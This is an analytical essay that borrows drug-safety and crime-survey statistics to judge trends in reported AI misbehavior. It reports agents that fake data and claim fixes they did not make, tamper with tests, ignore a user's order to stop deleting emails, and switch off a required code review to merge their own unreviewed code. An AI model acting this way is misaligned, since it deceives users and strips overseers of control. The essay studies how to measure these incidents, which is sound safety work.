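In 1984 J. C. P. Weber observed that British reports of side effects from anti-inflammatory drugs climbed until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then declined. The usual explanation of this "Weber effect" is that doctors watch a new drug closely and later stop reporting reactions they have come to expect. If so, reports fall even though patients are no safer.

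A peak in reports can also follow a peak in sales. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* used the quantity of each drug shipped as a substitute for the number of patients who took it, which was unavailable.

The Weber effect is well known but not always seen. Keith Hoffman and colleagues tested it in 2014 on FDA reports for 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010, and found that reporting generally did not follow Weber's curve. *Diverging Safety Signals* looked at European reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. Reports on nusinersen peaked at the end of its second year, as Weber predicted, but reports on the other two did not.

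An early peak in reports can also reflect a real peak in side effects. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* used data from a program designed to cover every patient who took the arthritis drug iguratimod. Reactions were most common immediately after launch and then became rarer, which looks like the Weber effect. But the decline did not track the number of patients on treatment, and the researchers attributed it to safety measures, including warnings to doctors.

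Complaints about a new AI model could peak because users are curious about it, because many try it at once, or because it has faults that the developer later fixes. An analyst can't correct for novelty by subtracting a standard curve of reports after launch, because drug safety researchers haven't found one that fits most drugs. Subtracting one anyway might hide a real improvement.

### Warnings and news coverage

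There is only weak evidence that regulators' warnings cause stimulated reporting, in which doctors report cases they would otherwise have ignored. In a second study from 2014, Hoffman and colleagues examined reports before and after FDA alerts. According to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, they found that the alerts had no significant effect on most reporting, except for certain drugs.

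European regulators have tried asking for reports more directly. They put some medicines on an "additional monitoring" list and use a black triangle on the leaflet to ask doctors and patients to report side effects. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) compared monthly reports for 11 substances in the 12 months before and after listing. None showed a significant immediate jump, though there was some gradual increase afterward. The gradual increase is harder to attribute to the listing, because the number of patients may also have been growing.

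Publicity can also draw reports away from other drugs. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* studied German reports on drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which fell between 2021 and 2022, possibly because people were prioritizing reports about COVID-19 vaccines. Attention to one drug can also increase reports about similar drugs, which *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* calls the "ripple effect". Similarly, a scandal about one company's AI agent could prompt users of rival agents to post their own stories.

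Media coverage can increase the number of reports far more than official notices do. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients and appearance in New Zealand but not its active ingredient. New Zealand's monitoring center had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, amid heavy news coverage, it received more than 1,400, roughly a 2,000-fold rise in the monthly rate (Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie, "Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare", 2009). Faasse and colleagues later found that reports rose after television items about the drug, particularly reports of symptoms those items had mentioned.

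Many of these patients probably did feel ill, since worry can produce symptoms and some may have reacted to the change of tablet. But the surge is very poor evidence that the drug had become anything like 2,000 times as harmful. News coverage can't make a coding agent misbehave the way worry can make a patient ill, but it can make users check the agent's work more carefully and post what they find.

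When several of these influences act at once, the count alone can't separate them. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* compared more than 20,000 German reports with prescription data and still concluded that nobody could determine how much each influence had contributed.

### Agent misbehavior posted on X

The closest AI equivalent of a spontaneous report is a social media post with a screenshot of what a model did. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts from X for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They compare their method with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts reports from patients without verifying each one.

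The paper counts incidents of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and "scheming-related" behavior that is misaligned but not covert, or covert but not misaligned. Some of the incidents resemble reward hacking. For example, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard and then made up data so that the fix would appear to work. Many others do not, as when an agent bulk-deleted a user's emails while she told it to stop. "Reward hacking" was one of the search terms, but the paper gives no separate count for it, so reward hacking could have risen, fallen or stayed level within the total.

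The researchers searched for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, contained either a word linked to scheming or an expression of alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, discarded clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot that clearly showed the behavior, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than an innocent one. Of the posts scored, 895 received 5 or more.

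Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. This step mattered because the deleted emails alone accounted for 112 posts. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest passing score.

They then compared the first 32 days with the last 32.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |
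| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |

Chance can't plausibly explain a rise this large. To check whether people were just talking more about scheming, the researchers divided the number of incidents by the number of posts that passed the first filter. That ratio rose about 2.9-fold.

False alarms probably don't explain the rise either. The researchers tested the scoring model on only 52 posts, where it agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. That test is too small to reveal a rare error, which could matter because so few posts pass. If the model wrongly passed one post in 1,000, then, ignoring duplicates, roughly 31 of the first 65 incidents and 53 of the last 319 would be false. Genuine incidents would have risen from 34 to 266, or nearly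 eightfold. A constant rate of false alarms would therefore make the increase look smaller, and false alarms could create an apparent increase only if the model made more of them per post over time.

Merging posts into incidents caused some smaller errors. The paper counts five posts about the coding company Replit as five incidents, although it describes one as a later report of a database deletion, another as a follow-up about a wiped codebase, and a third as a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion had made the news in July 2025, months before the study began. A few cases like this barely affect a total of 698, but they show that a post can appear long after the event.

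### What the 2.9-fold rise can mean

Dividing by the number of posts reasonably corrects for attention, but not for how much people used agents. The posts that passed the first filter include complaints about chatbots, secondhand stories and general worry. A programmer who goes from one agent session a day to ten gives agents ten times as many chances to misbehave, but probably doesn't write ten times as many posts about AI. Several popular agents came out during those five months, including the open-source OpenClaw, so agent use may well have grown much faster than discussion of scheming.

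The number of posts also doesn't measure how willing users were to share good evidence. An incident needs a clear transcript to score 5, but someone can complain about AI without posting one. Users may be more likely to save and post their own screenshots after other people's have attracted attention. Agents may also leave better evidence than chatbots, since a command log can show exactly which files an agent deleted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more use of agents or a change in reporting could explain the rise.

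In a hypothetical case, agent sessions double relative to the number of posts, and users become 45% more likely to post a clear transcript when they notice misbehavior. Reported incidents would then rise 2.9-fold relative to posts, even if the share of sessions with misbehavior stayed the same. If sessions instead grew fourfold relative to posts and users were no more likely to report misbehavior, the same 2.9-fold rise would mean that this share had fallen by more than a quarter.

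Dividing by the amount of discussion can also remove some of the real increase, because people will talk more about misbehavior if agents misbehave more. So 2.9 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much worse models became. Well-documented complaints did grow much faster than general discussion, which is a good reason to look at other data.

The researchers could run a better check on posts they already have. Their scoring model also labels ordinary errors and records whether a post contains a transcript, so they could count the transcripts in which an agent made an ordinary mistake. If that count also rose 4.9-fold, the most likely explanation would be heavier use and greater willingness to post. If it rose only 1.7-fold, a change in behavior would seem more plausible, though better models may also make fewer ordinary mistakes.

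### The record in July 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June. The Guardian received the findings first, and the press widely reported the near doubling in stories such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026).

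The increase looks less dramatic in the longer series. The rate was 10.0 incidents a day at the end of the original study in March, 5.3 in June and 9.9 in July. If the observatory still counts incidents in the same way, the rate roughly halved between March and June and then almost doubled in a month. The observatory's record, an average of 11.3 a day over the 30 days to August 7 according to DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), is only 13% above the March level.

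A steady increase in models' tendency to misbehave would not produce that pattern. New releases or publicity could cause sharp swings. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and on August 8 TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* described a month in which every leading model seemed to have escaped its constraints. Users who had read such stories may have been more likely to check what their agents had done and post about it. But publicity doesn't guarantee a lasting rise. The original study also received press coverage at the end of March, for example in TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026), and the count was still low in June.

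The share of incidents with more serious consequences also grew, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), whereas the growth in Europe's drug database came mainly from non-serious reports. The rise in severity is slight evidence of a real change, but people may also prefer to post dramatic cases when the subject is in the news. The observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to discuss problems in public. Most of this year's cases came from software developers, Eastern Eye reports, so the count is especially sensitive to the habits of that profession.

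Databases built from news stories can also record coverage of an incident count as a new incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. It logged the story about July's 300 incidents as a separate incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

Data from the same monitor show that the trend depends on the choice of comparison. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. On X, incidents rose relative to discussion of scheming. Both results can be true because the OECD covers a much wider range of harms and divides by a much broader category of news. Neither measure divides by the amount of AI use.

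### A reporting system for AI

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose an official reporting system for AI, modeled on those for drugs, aviation and cybersecurity. They reviewed 21 studies of existing systems and compared the designs of 11. Under their proposal, the main AI developers would have to report a narrow set of severe incidents, while users and companies that build on the models could report other problems voluntarily. Developers that reported promptly would get some legal protection unless they had been willfully negligent. Outside researchers could study anonymized reports.

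A standard report form would fix several problems with posts on X. It could record the model version, the date of the event and the date of the report. If reports jumped after a news story but most of the events were months old, analysts would know that the story had prompted people to report older events. They could also compare users' reports with developers' reports. A surge in users' reports with no matching rise in developers' reports would suggest that publicity had caused it, provided that the developers were monitoring the same products as before.

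Gailmard and colleagues accept that such reports can't show how large a risk is unless regulators also know how often people use the models. If developers had to supply monthly session counts, analysts could adjust the trend for growth in usage, which nobody can do with the posts on X. But the trend would still be affected by changes in reporting, which can be large. In the drug studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, reporting rates of 2% and 18% were both within the ordinary range, so a change in reporting could easily hide a moderate change in the hack rate.

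Gailmard and colleagues propose that regulators start with narrow definitions and revise them as they learn. This is a sensible way to catch new dangers, but it would also make trends harder to read, because each wider definition would raise the count and create a break in series. Regulators could avoid most of this problem by continuing to publish a separate count under the original definition.

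Most reward hacking would probably fall under the voluntary part of the system, because few cases are severe. Voluntary reports could still be very useful for discovering new kinds of hacks, because one detailed transcript can reveal a trick that no tester has thought of, even if the total number of sessions is unknown.

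## Comparing reports when usage is unknown

Drug regulators rarely know exactly how many people took a drug, so they often can't tell whether 30 reports of a side effect is a lot. Disproportionality analysis avoids this problem by testing whether an event makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. Drug safety organizations have screened their databases this way since the late 1990s, according to Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*.

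### The two-by-two table

The method sorts every report into one of four cells. In this invented example, AI models take the place of drugs and the event is test tampering, such as deleting a test that the code fails.

| | Test tampering | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 (a) | 170 (b) | 200 |
| Other models | 60 (c) | 1,140 (d) | 1,200 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides tampering's share of Model A's reports by its share of the other models' reports:

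PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 15% ÷ 5% = 3

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares tampering reports with all other complaints instead of with the total:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (30 / 170) ÷ (60 / 1,140) ≈ 3.4

Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, argued for the second measure. It also makes it easier to see why usage drops out. The number of tampering reports about Model A equals its sessions, times its tampering rate, times the chance that someone reports a case. The number of other complaints equals the same sessions, times the rate of other faults, times the chance that someone reports one of those. Dividing a by b cancels the sessions. If Model A's users are twice as willing as other people to report any fault, that cancels too. If users of every model report tampering more readily than other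 faults, this affects a/b and c/d equally and cancels in the final division. What remains is:

ROR = (A's tampering rate / A's rate of other faults) ÷ (other models' tampering rate / their rate of other faults)

One thing doesn't cancel, which is a habit of reporting one kind of fault in one particular model.

### Deciding what to flag

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set three minimum criteria for a signal, meaning a possible danger that deserves a closer look: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and chance alone would give a value of 4 or more about one time in twenty. Model A passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 28. For the ROR, analysts commonly require at least three reports and a 95%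 confidence interval entirely above 1, as in *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment*. Model A's interval runs from 2.1 to 5.3.

Evans and colleagues tried their criteria on British reports about 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The other 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The method therefore greatly shortens the list of reports that reviewers still have to read.

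Ratios become erratic when counts are small. Up to 1998, the World Health Organization's global database held one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Fusaroli and colleagues put the expected number at 0.03, which makes the raw ratio about 33. Andrew Bate and colleagues in 1998 and William DuMouchel in 1999 published Bayesian methods that deal with this problem. Their methods start by assuming that a drug is unremarkable and move the ratio away from 1 only as evidence accumulates. A simple version now in use adds half a report to both the observed and expected numbers, which cuts the ratio of 33 to 2.8. Model A has 30 tampering reports, compared with 10 expected at the other models' 5% share, so the same adjustment lowers its ratio only from 3 to 2.9.

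### Notoriety bias

Suppose a news story describes Model A's test tampering, and 30 more users report cases they would otherwise have ignored. The model's behavior hasn't changed, but tampering now accounts for 60 of Model A's 230 reports, or 26%, and the PRR rises from 3 to about 5.2. A Bayesian adjustment doesn't help, because it guards against chance results from small numbers of reports, and there are now plenty of reports.

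Drug safety specialists use the term "notoriety bias" for stimulated reporting concentrated on one drug and one event, so comparing reports with other reports can't remove it. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper, since retracted, had linked the MMR vaccine to autism, the global database received 42 reports of autism after the vaccine, when 0.4 were expected. According to Fusaroli and colleagues, reports of autism also rose disproportionately for other vaccines.

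Antoine Pariente and colleagues examined the bias in 2007, using French reports from before and after four safety alerts. Nobody had reported heart valve disease with the Parkinson's drug pergolide before the alert. Afterward, 63 reports came in, including five for cases that had occurred before the alert. The ratio jumped for pergolide, which does damage heart valves, but it also jumped for the MMR vaccine, which does not cause autism. A jump after publicity is therefore poor evidence for or against a real effect.

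Publicity doesn't always have this effect. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* compared reports on 31 drugs before and after an FDA alert or label change. The PRR rose for 14 drugs and fell for 17, and the study concluded that the bias does not exist in that database. I think this goes too far, because an average over 31 drugs can hide the few warnings that did have a strong and immediate effect. But the result suggests that an analyst shouldn't automatically dismiss a signal because it follows a warning.

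This bias especially affects new AI models because they have short reporting histories. If Model A had collected 2,000 reports, 300 of them about tampering, the same 30 extra reports would have raised its PRR only from 3 to about 3.3. Including event dates on a standard report form would help here too, as the five older pergolide cases illustrate.

Organized reporting can also distort the ratio. The global database contains 886 reports of anhedonia (an inability to feel pleasure) in people taking the cancer drug docetaxel, when 101 were expected. Fusaroli and colleagues found that 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, probably because they came from a single lawsuit. When reports listing that combination were excluded, there were 67, compared with 97 expected. A campaign against one AI company could easily produce a similar cluster.

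### Masking

A heavily reported problem with one drug can also hide the same problem with another, because it raises the level that counts as normal. Specialists usually call this masking. *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals* (Pariente, Didailler and colleagues, 2010) tested for it in French data.

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. They account for 43% of all reports of it in the global database. By 2003, the database held 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with the antidepressant venlafaxine, which looked unremarkable because 23 were expected. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin cases, 14 reports remained and only 6 were expected. With the statin cases left in, the venlafaxine signal did not appear until 2010.

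In the invented example, suppose that 100 of the other models' 1,200 reports concern Model B and that 10 of these 100 are about tampering. Model B has a PRR of 2.2 when compared with every model except Model A, so it gets flagged. Adding Model A to the comparison group lowers Model B's PRR to 1.6. Bad publicity from the news story about Model A then lowers it to 1.2, which makes Model B look better.

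Important masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported events, according to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*. Lists of AI cases are much smaller and can be very lopsided. For example, most of the cases METR's agent found came from Anthropic's own reports.

### Why the ratio can't show a trend

The table includes only sessions in which something went wrong, so it can't give the rate at which a model tampers. A PRR of 3 therefore doesn't show that Model A tampers three times as often as its rivals, or even that it tampers often. The same limitation applies when comparing this year's ratio with last year's.

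Suppose every model starts tampering twice as often, and tampering reports double to 60 for Model A and 120 for the others. The ROR stays at 3.4 and the PRR falls to 2.7, so neither measure shows that tampering has doubled. Suppose instead that Model A tampers as often as before, but its developer fixes half of its other faults. Other complaints fall from 170 to 85, and tampering's share of reports rises to 26%. The PRR climbs to 5.2, as it did after the news story, but this time because the model improved.

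Researchers often ignore these limits. They over-interpreted or misinterpreted their findings in more than two-thirds of published disproportionality studies, according to *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents READUS-PV, a checklist developed with a panel of 34 experts. Under the checklist, researchers should make clear that the method alone cannot prove causation or measure incidence, the rate at which new cases occur.

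A companion paper, *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024), adds that researchers can't use a signal to compare risks between drugs. They also shouldn't treat the absence of a signal as proof of safety or a low ratio as a sign that a drug protects patients, and they shouldn't base recommendations on the ratio alone. By these standards, nobody could use the invented table to rank AI models by how much they cheat.

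To estimate a trend, an analyst needs at least a rough figure for usage. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalog built from news stories, entries about chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that such responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%.

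These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. This is still better evidence about a trend than any ratio of reports, because it includes an estimate of the number of conversations.

### Using the method on AI reports

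No published study appears to apply the PRR or the ROR to an AI incident database. The closest work, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), looks for groups that a system harms unusually often. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users, which it assumes is known. In tests on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the method found groups already known to suffer more harm. The paper explicitly excludes catalogs of AI accidents because its method needs individual reports about a specific system.

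Their algebra would also work with models in place of groups. Model A accounts for 30 of the 90 tampering reports in the invented table. If it handled 10% of all sessions, its share of the reports would be 3.3 times its share of use. Suppose an analyst could also establish that Model A generates at most 25% more reports per case of tampering than the average model. She could then divide 3.3 by 1.25 and conclude that it tampers at least 2.7 times as often as average. Developers would only have to disclose shares of usage, which they may find easier than publishing exact session counts. But a news story could easily make the 25% assumption false, and the result would still only compare one model with the average, without showing whether tampering in general was rising.

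Either approach needs people to classify reports consistently. Drug regulators share a standard dictionary of medical terms, but reports of a single problem can still be split across several terms. Fusaroli and colleagues found no signal for "respiratory tract infection" with the cancer therapy tisagenlecleucel, based on three reports against two expected. When they added related terms such as pneumonia, there were 109 reports against 83 expected.

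AI databases lack an equally settled vocabulary. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents under two classification schemes and found that some kinds of incident are inherently ambiguous. Reviewers could reasonably file a deleted test under tampering, deception or data loss. If they filed half of Model A's tampering reports under deception but did not do the same for other models, Model A's PRR would fall from 3 to 1.5 and would no longer count as a signal. A language model could reduce this problem by applying one written rule to every report, including old ones.

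The models in the comparison group also have to do similar work. In the global drug safety database, insulin appears to be linked to stroke, with 167 reports when 114 were expected, but diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that listed diabetes as the reason for treatment, 81 linked insulin to stroke, fewer than the 166 expected. The same problem arises with models because a chatbot that only answers questions can't tamper with tests. Suppose all of Model A's reports came from programmers, but only 400 of the other models' 1,200 did. Tampering would then make up 15% of the coding reports for both, and the PRR among those reports would be 1.

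The small number of AI incident reports is another obstacle. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* drew on 18.3 million FDA reports after removing 3.4 million duplicates. With a few hundred AI incidents spread over many models, most cells of the table would hold too few cases to flag anything. The method would be better suited to a reporting system like the one Gailmard and colleagues propose than to today's catalogs. A developer could also apply it to the complaints it receives, comparing a new version with the previous one to notice quickly if tampering made up an unusual share.

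Someone would then have to read the reports, because their details can matter more than the ratio. Photosensitivity, an abnormal skin reaction to light, is not reported disproportionately often for the asthma drug montelukast. Yet in 2009, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the global database, identified it as a signal from 16 cases. In four of them, the reaction cleared up when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it came back when the patient started again. AI developers can run a similar check far more easily, by giving the old and new versions of a model the same task hundreds of times and counting how often each tampers with the tests.

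## Surveys of victims and random samples of transcripts

Police files, side-effect reports and posts on X all depend on someone deciding to report a problem. Victimization surveys avoid this by questioning a random sample of people. Surveying users about reward hacking would work badly because users miss so many hacks, but researchers can examine a random sample of transcripts instead.

### How the surveys work

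The Census Bureau carries out the US survey for the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Statisticians choose a sample of metropolitan areas and counties, then choose addresses within them (Tapp and Coen, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, 2025). Interviewers try to question everyone aged 12 or older at each address. They return every six months for three and a half years, and then a new household replaces the old one. In a typical year, they interview about 240,000 people in 150,000 households.

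Each interview starts with screening questions in everyday language, such as whether anyone has stolen something from the person or attacked them. For every incident the person mentions, the interviewer fills in a detailed report on what the offender did, whether there was a weapon, and how badly the victim was hurt. Statisticians later use these reports to classify the crime, so victims don't need to know the legal difference between theft and robbery.

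The questions cover the six months before the month of the interview. A short recall period helps because people forget minor incidents and tend to remember striking ones as more recent than they were. For each incident, the interviewer asks whether the police found out and, if they didn't, why not.

To get a rate, statisticians divide the estimated number of victimizations by the population. For 2024, they estimated 6.67 million violent victimizations among 286 million people, or 23.3 per 1,000.

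The survey in England and Wales is similar, but interviewers mostly meet people face to face, question only those aged 16 and over, and ask about the previous 12 months. The Office for National Statistics notes that interviews from April 2023 to March 2024 therefore cover crimes from as early as April 2022. This makes the survey slow to show a sudden change. Transcripts avoid problems of memory and timing because they have exact dates.

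### How much crime the police hear about

Direct estimates of the share of crimes reported to US police in 2024 were 24% for rapes and sexual assaults, 73% for robberies, 69% for aggravated assaults (those involving a weapon or a serious injury) and 40% for simple assaults. The share was 75% for motor vehicle thefts but only 25% for other household thefts.

The estimates can be very unstable. In 2023, the same survey estimated that 46% of rapes and sexual assaults and 42% of robberies were reported to police. If the robbery figures were exact, robberies reported to police would have risen from 1.1 to 1.6 per 1,000 people while the true rate fell from 2.6 to 2.2.

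The shift in the reported share of robberies is not reliable enough to believe. It passed the usual test of statistical significance, but Tapp and Coen tested dozens of changes, and a few would pass by chance even if nothing had changed. Robbery is also rare, and the 2024 figures come from only half the usual sample. The reported share of all violent crime rose only from 45% to 48%. A survey can give a good estimate of the overall reporting rate but a poor one for an uncommon crime such as robbery.

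### What the surveys miss

Victim surveys miss some crimes too. They can't count murders, because the victims can't be interviewed. The US survey also leaves out children under 12, homeless people, tourists, and people in prisons or nursing homes, as Lohr notes in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (2025).

Many people selected for the survey don't take part. In 2024, 60% of eligible households completed interviews, and 81% of the eligible people in those households did, so the survey reached about half of the people it was meant to reach. That share had fallen to about 41% by 2025. Statisticians give more weight to underrepresented groups, but they can't fully correct for people who refuse because of what happened to them.

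The way a survey asks its questions also affects its estimates. Victims of domestic abuse may not want to describe it to an interviewer, especially if the abuser is at home, so the survey in England and Wales includes a section that people complete privately. For the year ending March 2023, the estimated number of victims of domestic abuse involving force was 491,000 based on the private section and 72,000 based on the interviewers' questions. If statisticians had switched from the interviewers' questions to the private section, the number of victims would have seemed to rise almost sevenfold.

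Until October 2015, interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales didn't ask about fraud or computer misuse. When they began to, the first full-year estimate was 5.8 million incidents, nearly as many as the 6.3 million for all the other crimes in the survey. Police figures were no substitute, because victims seldom report these crimes. In the year ending March 2024, victims reported only 12% to the police or to Action Fraud, the national reporting center.

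The omission of fraud matters for the trend because the crimes that the survey did cover had been falling since the mid-1990s. Growth in fraud may have offset some of that fall, but nobody can now interview people about 1998. A monitor that checks for a fixed list of hacks can likewise miss growth in hacks that aren't on the list.

### Victims of repeated crimes

Some people suffer the same crime dozens of times a year. If a survey samples one person in 2,000, a single respondent who was attacked 50 times adds 100,000 attacks to the national estimate. The next year's sample may contain nobody like that, which would make violence appear to fall.

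Statisticians deal with this by capping the number of incidents they count. When an American victim can't describe each of many similar incidents separately, the survey counts at most 10. Statisticians in England and Wales set the cap for each type of crime at the 98th percentile, the number of incidents that only about 2% of victims exceed.

The cap makes the trend steadier but leaves many incidents out of the estimate. For the year ending March 2024, the capped estimate of violence in England and Wales was 1.1 million incidents and the uncapped estimate was 2.0 million. The uncapped estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 million to 3.0 million.

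A cap can also hide a real change. In a 2016 study, Sylvia Walby, Jude Towers and Brian Francis removed the English cap, then five incidents per victim, and used three-year averages to reduce noise instead. They found that the long fall in violence had stopped around 2009, though the official figures continued to decline. The difference came from violence by partners, relatives and acquaintances, who are more likely to attack the same person repeatedly. Publishing both capped and uncapped figures is safest, because a cap reduces noise by discarding the cases in which a persistent problem would show up.

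### Changing the questions without losing the trend

When survey designers find a better way to ask about crime, the new questions usually uncover more incidents, which makes crime appear to rise. Keeping the old questions keeps the results comparable with earlier years, but it also leaves the questions' faults uncorrected.

The US survey changed its questionnaire in 1992–93. Its designers added many short prompts to jog people's memories, asked more directly about rape, and reminded people to include attacks by someone they knew. For 18 months, interviewers used the old questionnaire with half the sample and the new one with the other half, which kept the effect of the new questions from being mistaken for a rise in crime. Charles Kindermann, James Lynch and David Cantor compared the two in 1997 and found that the measured rate of violence was about 50% higher with the new questionnaire,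 and the measured rate of rape more than doubled.

In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics did the same for the survey's second full redesign. It randomly assigned half the addresses in each sampled area to the old questionnaire and half to the new one. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, give the new questionnaire's results, which can be compared with the old one's. Violent crime rates are per 1,000 people, and property crime rates are per 1,000 households.

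| 2024 | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire | New ÷ old | Police heard about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 23.3 | 28.7 | 1.2 | 48% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Robbery | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 4.7 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 69% |
| Simple assault | 14.4 | 18.8 | 1.3 | 40% |
| Burglary and trespassing | 12.0 | 14.0 | 1.2 | 41% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 6.3 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 75% |
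| Other household theft | 79.3 | 104.6 | 1.3 | 25% |

In *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, the crime analyst Asher (2026) observes that the gap was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported. This makes sense if people are slower to tell an interviewer about incidents they didn't report to the police. However, motor vehicle theft doesn't fit the pattern.

The gap in violence is also less certain than it looks in the table. Truman and Tapp give a standard error of 1.89 for the new rate. If the old rate's error is similar, the difference of 5.4 has a margin of about ±5.2, so the true gap could be close to zero or more than 10. The gap in property crime is much clearer. Even without vandalism, which the new questionnaire adds to property crime, the new rate is 127.6 and the old one is 97.6, a difference of 30 with a margin of roughly ±10.

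Without the overlap, property crime would have appeared to rise in 2025. Interviewers used only the new questionnaire that year, and the preliminary rate, again without vandalism, was 102.0. That is nearly 5% above the old questionnaire's 2024 rate of 97.6, but 20% below the new questionnaire's 2024 rate of 127.6. The fall is the better estimate because it compares answers to the same questions.

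An analyst could extend the new series backward by multiplying the old property rates by 1.31 (127.6/97.6). This assumes the new questions would have uncovered the same proportion of extra crime in every earlier year, which becomes harder to defend the further back the series goes. Truman and Tapp tell readers not to compare the two sets of estimates.

### Thousands of real coding sessions

The closest AI counterpart to these surveys is Transluce's August 2026 study of about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of users' coding sessions on real projects, and the rest were Transluce's own.

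The researchers looked for two kinds of misbehavior. In "overselling", an agent describes its work to the user more favorably than the transcript supports, for example by saying that tests pass when it never ran them. In "monitor evasion", an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. One agent switched off a project's requirement that a person review new code, merged its own unreviewed code, and switched the requirement back on.

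Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript by following a written procedure. For monitor evasion, it had to identify a check, decide whether the check applied to the work, find an act that weakened it, and rule out that the user had knowingly approved. It classed a case as severe if the consequences were serious or the misconduct was flagrant. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then argued the opposite side of each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. Zhang reports these results:

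| | Sessions judged | Any case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling, public sample | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Monitor evasion, public sample | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Overselling, Transluce's sessions | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce's sessions | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

None of these figures measures the rate of reward hacking. Monitor evasion includes deleting a failing test, which is reward hacking, but also skipping a code review to save time. A bypass still counts as monitor evasion if the agent tells the user about it afterward.

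Monitor evasion was about 21 times as common in the public sample of sessions as in those at Transluce, and overselling was six times as common. Transluce's staff may have given their agents different tasks, used different models or imposed fewer formal checks, but we can't tell from the published figures which of these mattered.

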